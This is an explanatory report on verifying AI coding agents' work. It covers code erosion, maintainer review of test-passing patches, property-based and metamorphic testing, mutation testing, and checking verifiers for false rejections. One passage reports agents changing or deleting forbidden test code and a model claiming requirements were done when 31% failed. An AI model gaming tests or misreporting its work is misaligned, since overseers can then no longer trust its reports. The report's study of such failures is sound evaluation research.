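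Erosion increased over the checkpoints in 77% of the agents' runs. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human-maintained Python projects. A second measure, the share of duplicated or needlessly long code, averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the human projects. The human histories aren't an exact comparison, because a single change to an existing project may be much smaller than a checkpoint.

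Cleaner code did not pass more tests. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid common forms of bad code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the strict success rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Erosion may still make later changes more expensive. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last, although some of this increase is expected as a program grows. A verifier that checks only current behaviour would not detect erosion.

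### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers do consider whether new code is acceptable to keep. METR (2026) studied how often they would accept patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI models, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, although they could sometimes have guessed.

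The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers differ in their judgements, and here they worked without the usual automatic checks. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers approved a model's patches for 34% of tasks, for example, the model's adjusted rate was 50%. This correction assumes that noise in the reviews lowers the approval rates of human and AI patches by the same proportion.

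About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project, even after allowing for the noise. The approval rate was on average 24.2 points below the automatic score with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it.

The adjusted difference was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so part of the variation may reflect how strict that person was. Maintainers also reject patches for very different reasons:

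| Main reason for rejection | Example | Does the program misbehave? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't solve the reported problem | Yes |
| Damage to other code | The patch solves the problem but breaks another feature | Yes |
| Code quality | The patch is needlessly long or ignores the project's conventions | Not necessarily |

The first two kinds are false acceptances, because the program passed the tests but doesn't work. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro also found tests that accept incomplete work. A patch with poor style is a false acceptance only if the specification includes the project's conventions. A maintainer may consider following them an obvious part of the job, while a user who wants the fault fixed may not care. The 24 points combine these cases, so they don't estimate how many accepted patches contain bugs.

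The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may have fewer functional faults or better code quality.

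The agents had only one try, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and it expects better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. An unnecessary helper function may take a minute to remove, but a fix based on a misunderstanding of the problem may need a complete rewrite.

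Quality matters more when a change is larger. The human patches in the SWE-bench sample changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier METR (2025) study of 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, the human changes averaged over 500 lines. The agents in that study often wrote working code that developers couldn't easily use as it was, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or had other quality problems.

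The choice of standard also greatly affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon on SWE-bench Verified of about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

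### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

An agent can also pass a high share of tests while rarely finishing the job. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., November 2026) presents 101 programming assignments in a simulated company. The agent receives a short note and must find the full requirements by asking 26 simulated colleagues and searching the company's records. It then writes the code, and hidden tests check it.

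In Cornelißen (2026), *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour, but GPT-6 Astra completed just 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. The assignments are large, with reference answers that add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average.

Some difference between the two rates is inevitable. If an assignment had five independent requirements and an agent had a 63% chance of meeting each, it would complete about 10% of such assignments. With six requirements, it would complete about 6%. The results are consistent with five to six independent requirements per assignment, though the real assignments surely have more requirements than that, and these depend on each other.

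Another experiment shows that this simple model is wrong. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its share of passed tests rose to nearly 79%. With five or six independent requirements, the completion rate should then have risen to between 24% and 31%, but it stayed at 8 of 101 assignments. The extra information must have helped mainly with assignments that still failed for other reasons. A verifier that reported only the share of passed tests would have shown a large improvement even though a customer who needed finished work was no better off.

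Other evaluations find a similar difference between partial and complete success. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents averaged 78.1% in a test of payment software by Stripe, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

The agents' own reports don't reliably show whether the work is done. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done in *SWE-CoWork*, but 255 of them, or 31%, failed their tests. Cornelißen reports that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests. A language model played the simulated colleagues, and real colleagues might have noticed some of these mistakes or given clearer answers, but a false report of finished work would still be unacceptable.

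A verifier can test the code behind an agent's report, but it must check the report separately if the customer will rely on it. *sudo L7* (2026) does this in a benchmark that tests whether agents can do the work of senior engineers. More than half of the criteria that an attempt must meet concern something other than whether the code works. An attempt can fail because the agent didn't warn about a risk or made one exaggerated claim. Even the strongest agents pass only about half of their attempts.

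## Properties that every correct solution must have

Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. A verifier could compare the function's output with that of another sorting program, or it could check directly that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. Every correct output must have this property, and the verifier can check it on any list without knowing the right answer in advance.

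Checking that a sorting function's output is in order isn't enough, because a function that always returns an empty list would pass. The verifier also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Only one output for each input passes both checks, so the verifier rejects every wrong output and accepts every correct sorting function, whatever method it uses.

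The same approach lets a verifier try thousands of request sequences on the ledger, including combinations of features that nobody thought to test. It leaves the design to the agent. But finding enough properties is harder for a ledger than for sorting.

### How property-based testing works

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, presented a small tool that tests properties automatically. The tester writes each property as a short function that returns true or false, and the tool runs it on random inputs. This method, property-based testing, has five steps:

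1. The tester states a property, for example that reversing a list twice gives back the original list.
2. A generator, which is code that produces random inputs, makes a list.
3. The tool runs the program on that list and checks the property.
4. If the property holds, the tool tries another list. By default it stops after 100.
5. If the property fails, the tool searches for a smaller list that also fails, and reports it.

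Shrinking is the search for a smaller input that still fails a test. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, added a version of it to the tool. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) describes how QuickCheck now removes elements from a failing list or moves its numbers towards zero, as long as the test still fails. Hughes demonstrates this with the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. QuickCheck almost always reports the list [0, 1], whichever random list first disproved the claim, because a counterexample needs two different numbers and these are the smallest.

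For the ledger, a random sequence of 200 requests and restarts might reveal that a service loses its record of used identifiers when it restarts. Shrinking could reduce the sequence to five steps: open an account with 2 cents, open another with 0, transfer 1 cent from the first to the second, restart the service, and send the same transfer again. The first account then holds 0 cents instead of 1. It has to start with 2 cents because, with only 1, the repeated transfer would fail for lack of money and hide the fault. An evaluator can follow these steps by hand and decide whether the ledger or the property is wrong.

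The method finds faults even in widely used software. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had language models write properties and generators for ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23.

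### Common forms of property

The most obvious property is that the output equals the right answer, but a test of that property has to compute the answer itself. Hughes points out that testing a list-reversing function this way requires a second reversing function, which takes as much work to write as the first and may contain the same mistake. The forms in the table mostly avoid this problem.

| Form | What must be true | Example |
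|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | The result of a call fits its input | An account opened with 500 cents has a balance of 500 |
| Round trip | Reversing an operation restores the original | Decompressing a compressed file gives the original bytes |
| Idempotence | Doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once | Sorting a sorted list changes nothing |
| Metamorphic relation | Two related inputs give related outputs | Without one-way streets, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the one from B to A |
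| Agreement with a model | The program and a much simpler one agree after every command | After any series of transfers, the balances match those in a plain table |

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed metamorphic relations for programs whose output is hard to check. *Gimitest* (2026), which applies them to reinforcement learning, gives the general form. For a program *P* and any two inputs *x* and *y*,

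*r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*) ⟹ *r<sub>o</sub>*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*)).

If the inputs are related by *r<sub>i</sub>*, the outputs must be related by *r<sub>o</sub>*. In the route example, *r<sub>i</sub>* means that *y* is the same journey as *x* in the opposite direction, and *r<sub>o</sub>* means that the two routes have the same length, though they may otherwise differ.

Chen and colleagues also split a route at one of its stops. If the route is the shortest, the shortest distances from the start to that stop and from that stop to the end must add up to the route's length. In their example, a faulty program fails to keep the smaller of two distances and returns a route of length 34. This error would be hard to spot in a large network, but checking the return journey and the two partial journeys reveals it.

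Agreement with a model is the most demanding form in the table. Hughes tests a search tree, a branching structure for finding stored values quickly, against an ordinary sorted list. Let α be a function that lists the contents of a tree *t*. For every operation on the tree, such as inserting a value, and the matching operation on the list, the test requires

α(*operation*<sub>tree</sub>(*t*)) = *operation*<sub>list</sub>(α(*t*)).

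If this always holds for each operation, it holds for every sequence of operations, because each operation starts from matching contents. The equation compares only the contents, so trees of different shapes can pass.

A model of the ledger needs only a table of balances and a set of used identifiers, with no network or disk. The verifier sends the same random commands to the model and the service and compares the balances after each one. This resembles a parity test, but the author can omit from the model any behavior the specification leaves open.

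Simultaneous requests complicate the comparison. If an account holds 100 cents and two clients each try to transfer 60 from it, one transfer must fail, but either one may. The verifier can run the model in both orders and accept a match with either result. But ten simultaneous requests have 3,628,800 possible orders, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. A property such as "no balance falls below zero" must hold in every order, so the verifier can check it without knowing which order occurred.

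### Necessary and sufficient properties

Let *S* be the valid set and *P<sub>i</sub>* the set of results that satisfy property *i*. The property is necessary if every valid result satisfies it, so that *S* ⊆ *P<sub>i</sub>*. If all *k* properties are necessary, every valid result satisfies all of them. The verifier may also pass some results that violate a property on an input it didn't try. Its accepted set *A* is therefore at least as large as the set of results that satisfy all the properties:

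*S* ⊆ *P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *P<sub>k</sub>* ⊆ *A*.

As long as the tests run reliably, a verifier that checks only necessary properties never rejects a correct solution, even if there are 10<sup>19</sup> correct solutions and the test author can think of only three. Adding a test for another necessary property doesn't change this, whereas each test added for a particular solution may exclude another valid design.

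The verifier can still accept an invalid result for two reasons. The properties may be too weak to rule it out, or the verifier may not have tried an input on which the result violates one of them. Trying more inputs solves only the second problem. For *A* to equal *S*, every result that satisfies all the properties must also be valid, and the tests must expose every violation.

A necessary property can be too weak to rule out incorrect solutions. For example, reversing a list twice must return the original list, but a function that returns every list unchanged also passes this test. Claessen and Hughes give two laws that together are sufficient: reversing a one-element list leaves it unchanged, and reversing two joined lists gives the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. These laws determine the reversal of any longer list because it can be split into single elements.

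Hughes found similar weaknesses in his tests of a search tree, where every stored key must be in the right order. Functions that always returned an empty tree would pass all his tests of this order. When he planted eight bugs, these tests missed five. Comparison with the sorted list found all eight.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how well necessary properties work in another field, checking mathematical models that language models write from word problems. One such problem is finding the cheapest way to meet demand with limited supplies. Any correct model must give sensible results when the numbers change. For example, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse.

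Checks based on necessary properties rejected none of 326 correct models. An earlier method rejected 54.9% of them because it requires the best result to change by at least 5% after an extreme change to a limit. A correct model can fail that test, since cutting the supply of something the best plan doesn't use may not change the result.

The properties caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error that Li and Hai inserted into correct models. They caught 40.4% of the inserted errors that left the answer to the original problem unchanged, all of which a comparison with a reference answer would have missed. They never caught the error of doubling all the costs or profits in a model, but the best plan stays the same despite that error.

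The guarantee against false rejections depends on the properties being necessary. In a more realistic test, a language model had to work out from the text what each number meant, such as whether it was a limit or a cost. The strictest version of the method then flagged 155 of 562 models that had given the right answer. Li and Hai traced 76.8% of these flags to misread numbers, which produced properties that weren't true of the problem.

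Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, also found that verifiers written by language models err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. They instruct the models to check only outcomes that the task requires, and to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from wrong. For example, a check should test an error's type but not its exact message.

### The ledger's properties

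The ledger's instruction implies at least four properties. A service that refuses every transfer satisfies all of them.

| Property | A fault that violates it | Why a service that refuses every transfer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers conserve the total: all balances together equal the money that the accounts started with | Simultaneous transfers overwrite each other's balances | No money moves |
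| No overdraft: no balance is ever below zero | Two transfers spend the same money | No balance falls |
| A repeated request has one effect: sending it again changes no balance | The service forgets used identifiers in a restart | Neither request changes anything |
| Replaying the history gives the balances: each account holds its starting balance, plus confirmed transfers in, minus confirmed transfers out | The service loses a confirmed transfer in a crash | The history is empty |

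Real ledgers follow similar rules. TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, records each transfer as a debit on one account and a credit on another, which conserves the total. According to its documentation, replaying past events can always recover the database's state. An optional setting prevents an account's debits from exceeding its credits.

Each property must be worded precisely, or a correct solution may fail it. Suppose a client reads account A, which holds 100 cents, then someone transfers 30 cents from A to B, which was empty, and then the client reads B. The client sees 100 and 30, so the total looks 30 cents too high even though the ledger is correct. The verifier should wait until all transfers have finished before adding up the balances.

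If the service crashes before it replies to a transfer request, the specification allows the money to have moved or not. The replay property must accept both outcomes, so it treats only confirmed transfers as certain. Once the verifier resends the request and receives a confirmation, the transfer must count exactly once.

The verifier should also keep its own history of transfers, based on the confirmations it received. If it relied on the ledger's list instead, a service could lose a transfer from both the list and the balances and still pass.

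The table lacks a requirement that a transfer succeed when both accounts exist, the identifier is new, the amount is valid and the sender has enough money. The replay property then ensures that the transfer moves the right amount between the right accounts. Zhang and colleagues address this problem with a general rule that an attempt at a task must fail if it does nothing.

Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which rule out bad events, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. The four properties in the table are safety properties, while the requirement that a funded transfer succeed is a liveness property. A test can't wait forever, so the verifier needs a time limit to check liveness. The ledger's instruction doesn't give one, so the limit should be long enough that a slow but correct service still passes.

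Independent tests of TigerBeetle show that a real ledger can have both kinds of fault. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (2025) reports only two safety problems: queries with several conditions could miss results, and a debugging interface gave wrong timestamps. It also reports seven crashes, and that the software retried some requests forever. A transfer retried forever breaks none of the four properties in the table, although the customer's money never arrives. The missing query results wouldn't break them either, since none of the four concerns queries.

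The five ledger properties allow all 729 combinations of replies in the earlier example. Every acceptable error format includes a status code, so the verifier can determine from that code alone whether a transfer failed. It can get everything else it needs from the balances.

### How many inputs a verifier needs

Even a complete set of properties is useful only if the verifier tries an input that exposes the defect. Let *f* be the probability that one random input does so. The defect then escapes one test with probability 1 − *f*, and escapes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability of catching it is

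1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a defect shows on 1 input in 1,000, then 1,000 inputs catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. To find how many inputs would give a 95% chance, we set (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*.

The approximation works well when *f* is small. For a defect that shows on 1 input in 1,000, it gives about 3,000 inputs.

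| Share of inputs that expose the defect | Chance of catching it with 100 inputs | Chance with 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.996% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 3 million |

The last row describes a defect that appears only when an input has three particular features. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, all three occur together in one input in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). At a tenth of a second per input, running 3 million inputs takes about 83 hours on one machine.

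A badly broken program is much easier to reject. If it has ten independent defects that each show on 1 input in 1,000, about 1 input in 100 exposes at least one, so testing 300 inputs gives a 95% chance of rejecting it. Almost correct programs are the hardest to reject, and capable agents may submit many of them.

An input can also trigger a defect without the property failing, which makes *f* smaller. Hughes used two logically equivalent properties to test for the same bug in an operation that merges two trees. One looked up a single random key in the merged tree and took 50 tests on average to find the bug. The other compared the tree's entire contents with the model and took 8.4. If every test of a given property were equally likely to find the bug, these averages would correspond to an *f* of 2% and 12%, and a 95% chance of finding the bug would take about 149 tests with the first property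 and 24 with the second.

Across seven of his planted bugs, counting only the properties that could find the bug, postconditions needed an average of 77 tests, metamorphic relations 56, and comparisons of the tree with the model 5.8. These averages come from one small program, so the exact ratios won't carry over to a ledger. But the reason for the difference probably will, since checking every balance after a transfer can reveal faults that checking one random account would miss.

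### Generators that reach rare cases

The probability *f* depends on how the generator chooses its inputs, so a better generator can catch the same defect with far fewer tests. If the generator includes each of the three features in half of the inputs instead of 1%, all three occur together in one input in eight. A 95% chance of catching the defect then takes 23 inputs instead of 3 million.

For the ledger, a simple generator might pick each transfer's identifier at random from a trillion possibilities. Identifiers would almost never repeat, so the verifier would rarely test how the service handles repeated requests. A targeted generator could resend an earlier request a fifth of the time, restart the service often, and use only three or four accounts so that many transfers affect the same balances. It could also choose amounts close to the sender's balance, where a faulty limit is most likely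 to show.

Hughes measured the effect of a similar change. When his generator chose keys from its usual range, a random key was already in the tree in only 21% of tests, so most tests of updating or deleting a key were uninteresting because the key was missing. Choosing keys from a much smaller range raised the share to 55%.

Some inputs are too rare to find by generating inputs at random and discarding the unsuitable ones. Suppose a function inserts a number into a list that must already be in order. A random list of ten different numbers has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being in order. Short lists are in order much more often, so they make up most of the tests that remain. In one run by Claessen and Hughes, 81 of the 100 tests inserted a number into a list with at most one element. They fixed this with a generator that produces only ordered lists.

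Claessen and Hughes had a worse experience with a program that makes two formulas identical by filling in their variables. The program passed every test, but in over 95% of the relevant tests one formula was a single variable, which is trivial to match. A custom generator made each pair by replacing different parts of one random formula with variables, which reduced the share of trivial cases to between 20% and 25%. They warn that passing many trivial tests creates "a false sense of security".

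For programs that read a complex language, specialised generators can still be better than those that language models write. Naziri and colleagues found that specialised generators reached more of the code in compilers and the database PostgreSQL than the stronger of their two model-based systems did, but less of the code in PyTorch, a machine learning library.

A targeted generator must produce only permitted inputs. If it sent the ledger a transfer of half a cent, for which the instruction defines no reply, a failed check wouldn't show that the ledger was wrong. The generator also reflects its author's guesses about where faults are likely, so a verifier should also use broader random inputs, which might find a combination the author didn't expect.

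### When checking is cheaper than solving

Many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification. Solving a sudoku may require trying many candidates, but anyone can quickly check that each row, column and box of a finished grid contains all nine digits. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

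Some properties are also harder to check than others. For a route between two towns, a verifier can easily check that each road exists and that the roads connect the towns. Checking that no shorter route exists is much harder, which is why Chen and colleagues turned to metamorphic relations.

The task can make this cheaper by asking the agent for evidence. Suppose the agent also submits a number *d* for every junction, with *d* = 0 at the start. For each road of length *w* from junction *u* to junction *v*, the verifier checks that

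*d*(*v*) ≤ *d*(*u*) + *w*.

Adding these inequalities along any route shows that the route is at least as long as *d* at the destination. If the submitted route has that length, it must be a shortest one. The verifier checks each road only once and doesn't search for a route.

Checking that a million numbers are in order takes 999,999 comparisons, while sorting them by comparison typically takes about 20 million. But Chen and colleagues note that checking a sorted list completely and with certainty takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, as sorting does. Randomised checks are faster but leave a small chance of error. The extra checking time matters when a program has to check its own output on every run. It matters much less for an agent's work, because a few more seconds of computing are trivial after an eight-hour attempt.

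Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but a layperson can check quickly. This is true of faults that a visitor can see, but a layperson who tried the ledger for an afternoon would almost certainly not notice that it moves money twice after a badly timed crash. A program is harder to check than a finished sudoku, which is a single answer, because the program has to give the right answer to every permitted input. Checking one output may take a millisecond, but gaining confidence in the whole program may require checking millions.

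Wei points out that people can make verification easier by doing work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Writing properties and generators is another example. An engineer might need days to write good ones for the ledger, but a computer can then apply them to thousands of attempts, including ones with designs the engineer never considered.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In his account, a task is verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, checks are fast and can run on many solutions at once, the verdict closely follows the solution's quality, and the score can rank solutions from better to worse. His main evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and AI systems have solved them. This evidence is limited because,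 as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular, which leaves few for comparison.

The ledger's properties easily meet some of these conditions, since checks are fast and can run in parallel on separate machines. Ranking imperfect ledgers is harder. If each ledger were scored by the share of properties it satisfies, the service that refuses every transfer would get 80%, because it satisfies four of the five. A ledger that handles nearly all transfers correctly could get only 40%, because losing one transfer and the record of its identifier in a crash could violate three properties.

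## How to tell whether the properties are right and sufficient

The ledger's five properties came partly from the instruction and partly from an engineer's sense of what any ledger must do. Either source can be wrong or incomplete, which leads to false rejections or false acceptances. The author should therefore test the properties before using them to score agents.

### Where properties come from

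In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write test oracles or act as them. It sorts the studies by source of authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend a verdict.

A check's authority depends on where its author got the expected result. Suppose a check requires a leap-year function to return false for 1900. Its author may have read the calendar rule, copied the output of an existing function, or relied on memory, but only the rule could settle a dispute about whether the check is correct. The table gives the review's counts, with invented examples of how each source could mislead the ledger's author.

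| Main source of authority | Studies | Possible error in the ledger's properties |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | 35 | The instruction doesn't say whether refused transfers belong in an account's list, so the author guesses |
| Existing code or its tests | 17 | The old ledger numbers accounts 1, 2, 3, so the author requires rising numbers |
| A language model's own knowledge | 17 | The model expects a transfer from an account to itself to fail, because it has seen services that refuse one |
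| A person's criteria | 7 | An accountant wants the newest transfer first, as in her usual software |
| A separate program | 5 | Both programs forget used identifiers in a restart, so comparing them reveals nothing |
| An earlier version | 2 | The earlier version refused to transfer an account's whole balance, and the check preserves the mistake |

Mughal and Bilal argue that the source of a check limits how far anyone can trust it. Their argument is conceptual rather than based on measurements, and they accept that a well-tested program can be a better guide than a defective specification.

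Properties copied from existing code are risky when the agent is free to design its own program, because they can preserve the code's bugs, as a parity test can. Even a program without bugs behaves in ways that nobody required. Daikon, a tool that Naziri and colleagues mention, infers likely invariants from recordings of a program's runs. From the old ledger's runs, such a tool could correctly infer that each new account number is larger than the last, but a ledger with random account numbers may be just as good.

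Documentation can cause the same problem. Naziri and colleagues had a language model trace the sources of 500 model-written property tests, and estimate that 78% of the properties were stated in documentation and 14% in code. The estimate is rough, since a second model agreed on the source for only 75% of a sample. The researchers wanted to find bugs in existing programs, so they were right to rely on each program's own manual. But an agent building a new database has to follow the manual of an existing one, such as PostgreSQL, only if the task says so.

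### Properties written by language models

A language model can write properties far faster than an engineer, but early results were poor. In 2023, Vikram and colleagues had models write property tests for 40 functions from ten Python libraries. With their best model and instructions, only 41% of the tests ran without error and passed on the library's code, as Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues report in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025). The tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties. A test could fail because it was broken or asserted a false property, or pass because it was too trivial to reveal a fault.

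Maaz and colleagues used an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that reads a package's code and documentation, proposes properties and tests them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the test is wrong, then either writes a bug report or corrects the test. It wrote 984 reports on 100 Python packages. The researchers excluded the fifth of the reports that a model had scored lowest and reviewed a random 50 of the rest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, and 32% to be valid and worth reporting.

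One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, a numerical library, that sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from a distribution that has none. Other reports relied on properties that the developers had never promised. For example, LookupDict, a class in a library for web requests, looks like a variant of Python's ordinary dictionary, so the agent tested whether it behaved like one, though its maintainer had never meant it to.

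The agent also required that a function for the date of Easter always return a Sunday, a property most people would readily have accepted. The function returned other days for some years in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ.

Naziri and colleagues later ran Vikram's tool and Maaz's agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on the ten programs in their study. They examined 30 distinct test failures from each. Real faults caused 9 of the failures from Maaz's agent (95% confidence interval 17% to 48%) and 4 of those from Vikram's tool (5% to 30%). The intervals overlap, so the samples don't show which tool is better. They also don't show that Opus 5 is worse than Opus 4.1, because Maaz and colleagues sampled only failures that their agent had already judged to be bugs.

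These rates don't measure how often the properties would reject a correct solution. Suppose a model writes 100 properties, 5 of them false. On a mature program, the true properties might reveal 2 faults while all 5 false ones fail, so only 2 of the 7 failures are real. On an agent's poor first attempt, the true properties might reveal 40 faults, so 40 of the 45 failures are real. The properties are the same in both cases, and a verifier that requires all 100 to hold could reject every correct solution because of the 5 false ones.

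One remedy is to run the properties on a program believed to be correct and discard those that fail. Mughal and Bilal found that such filters were the leading defence against invented requirements. But the filter keeps a property when a model has mistaken the program's incidental behaviour for a requirement, and it discards any true property that the program violates.

Revising tests can also hide faults. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the agent reported that a PyTorch function failed when called with no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer made such calls. Another of the agent's tests discards every query that PostgreSQL rejects, since the query might be invalid, so it can't detect a database that rejects valid queries. Similarly, four of the ledger's properties can't detect a service that rejects every transfer.

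Models can also use properties while they write code. He and colleagues (2025) had one language model write a program and another derive property tests from the problem description, then used the test failures to guide revisions. According to Maaz and colleagues, this gave better results than a similar process that tested single examples. Because the properties come from the description rather than the program, the first model's coding mistakes don't affect them. But if both models misread the description in the same way, the tests will confirm the misreading.

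### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures how many faults a set of checks can catch. The evaluator makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the checks on every copy. For example, one mutant of the ledger might reject a transfer of the sender's whole balance. This violates the requirement that a funded transfer succeed, but the verifier detects the fault only if its generator tries exactly that amount. When a mutant passes every check, the author can add a property or improve the generator.

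Some mutants are still correct programs. If the ledger debits one account and credits another in a single database transaction, swapping the two steps changes nothing that a client can observe. Let *M* be the number of mutants, *E* the number that are still correct, and *K* the number of faulty ones that the checks catch. Then

mutation score = *K* / (*M* − *E*).

If 15 of 100 mutants are still correct and 60 of the 85 faulty ones are caught, the score is 60/85, or 71%. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) also removes duplicates, since they add nothing to the test.

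Properties written by people can miss most planted faults. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) reports that human-written properties for one collection of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) caught an average of 31.7% of planted faults. The study counts model-written properties as effective if they come close to this score, which is a low standard for a verifier.

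A high mutation score doesn't prove that a verifier is good, because an overly strict verifier also scores high. A verifier that compares a solution's source code with the reference answer catches every mutant but also rejects nearly every other correct solution. If the checks fail a mutant that is still correct, the author has found a false rejection.

Mutants are useful only if they resemble real mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that catching mutants correlates with catching real faults. It also describes a system at Meta that plants particular classes of fault and then generates tests to catch them. But researchers rarely use mutants to check model-written oracles. Of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review, 13 did, while 52 compared the oracle with a known one.

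Some faults go undetected because a program's output doesn't show enough of what it did. Naziri and colleagues give the example of cronie, which runs jobs at set times. Its manual defines which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it read a line. A model worked around this by writing a test that fills the file with 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, then adds the line in question and checks for an error. An error would show that cronie read the line as a setting. The test works for cronie but would be wrong for a scheduler with a different limit.

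### Plausible wrong repairs

A small random fault may not resemble the mistakes an agent makes when it misunderstands a task. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) therefore also tests its verifiers on plausible wrong repairs. The benchmark has 105 tasks in which an agent can edit a program's code and use its graphical interface. Each verifier must pass a reference repair and fail both the original faulty program and several "negative repairs", which meet only part of the requirement.

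One task concerns a date field in a web form. If the user clears the field, the program should remove the selected date, but if the user types an invalid date, the program should keep the previous one. A negative repair removes the date in both cases. A verifier that only tested clearing the field would accept this repair.

For the ledger, negative repairs could include a service that keeps used identifiers only in memory, one that confirms a transfer before saving it, and one that locks only the sender's account. All three would probably work in a short demonstration. Agents' failed attempts are another good source of negative repairs, since they show which mistakes agents actually make.

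In CUA-SWE, a language model writes the task, its tests and the negative repairs, and people review the result. If the model and the reviewers both overlook a possible mistake, the tests and the negative repairs may both omit it. Some tests also inspect a program's internal state, such as the data behind a game board. These tests give exact verdicts, but they could fail a repair that plays correctly and stores the board differently. Negative repairs can't reveal such an error, because the verifier is supposed to reject all of them.

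### Trying correct solutions

To find false rejections, the author needs correct solutions from people or models that haven't seen the verifier. If the verifier rejects a share *m* of all valid solutions, the probability that 30 random ones pass is (1 − *m*)<sup>30</sup>. We set this to 0.05 and solve for *m*:

*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095.

If 30 independently sampled valid solutions all pass, we can be 95% confident that the verifier rejects at most about 10% of valid solutions. Lowering this bound to 5% takes 59 passes in a row, and 1% takes 299. One pass gives a bound of 95%, so testing the verifier on the reference answer alone provides almost no evidence about how often it rejects valid solutions. The reference answer also isn't an independent sample if the author wrote the tests around it.

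If a solution fails, someone has to decide whether the solution or the verifier is wrong. After correcting the verifier, the author should restart the count with new solutions, because the corrected verifier already fits the old ones. The author also has to establish without the verifier that the solutions are valid, because keeping only the solutions it passes would guarantee a perfect result.

The bound holds only if the 30 solutions are representative. Suppose one model writes all 30 ledgers and always uses database transactions, so they respond quickly, but a fifth of all valid ledgers queue transfers and sometimes take three seconds to respond. If the verifier allows only two seconds, all 30 solutions may pass even though it rejects up to 20% of valid ledgers. The author should therefore use several models and some human builders, and ask for designs that the models rarely choose.

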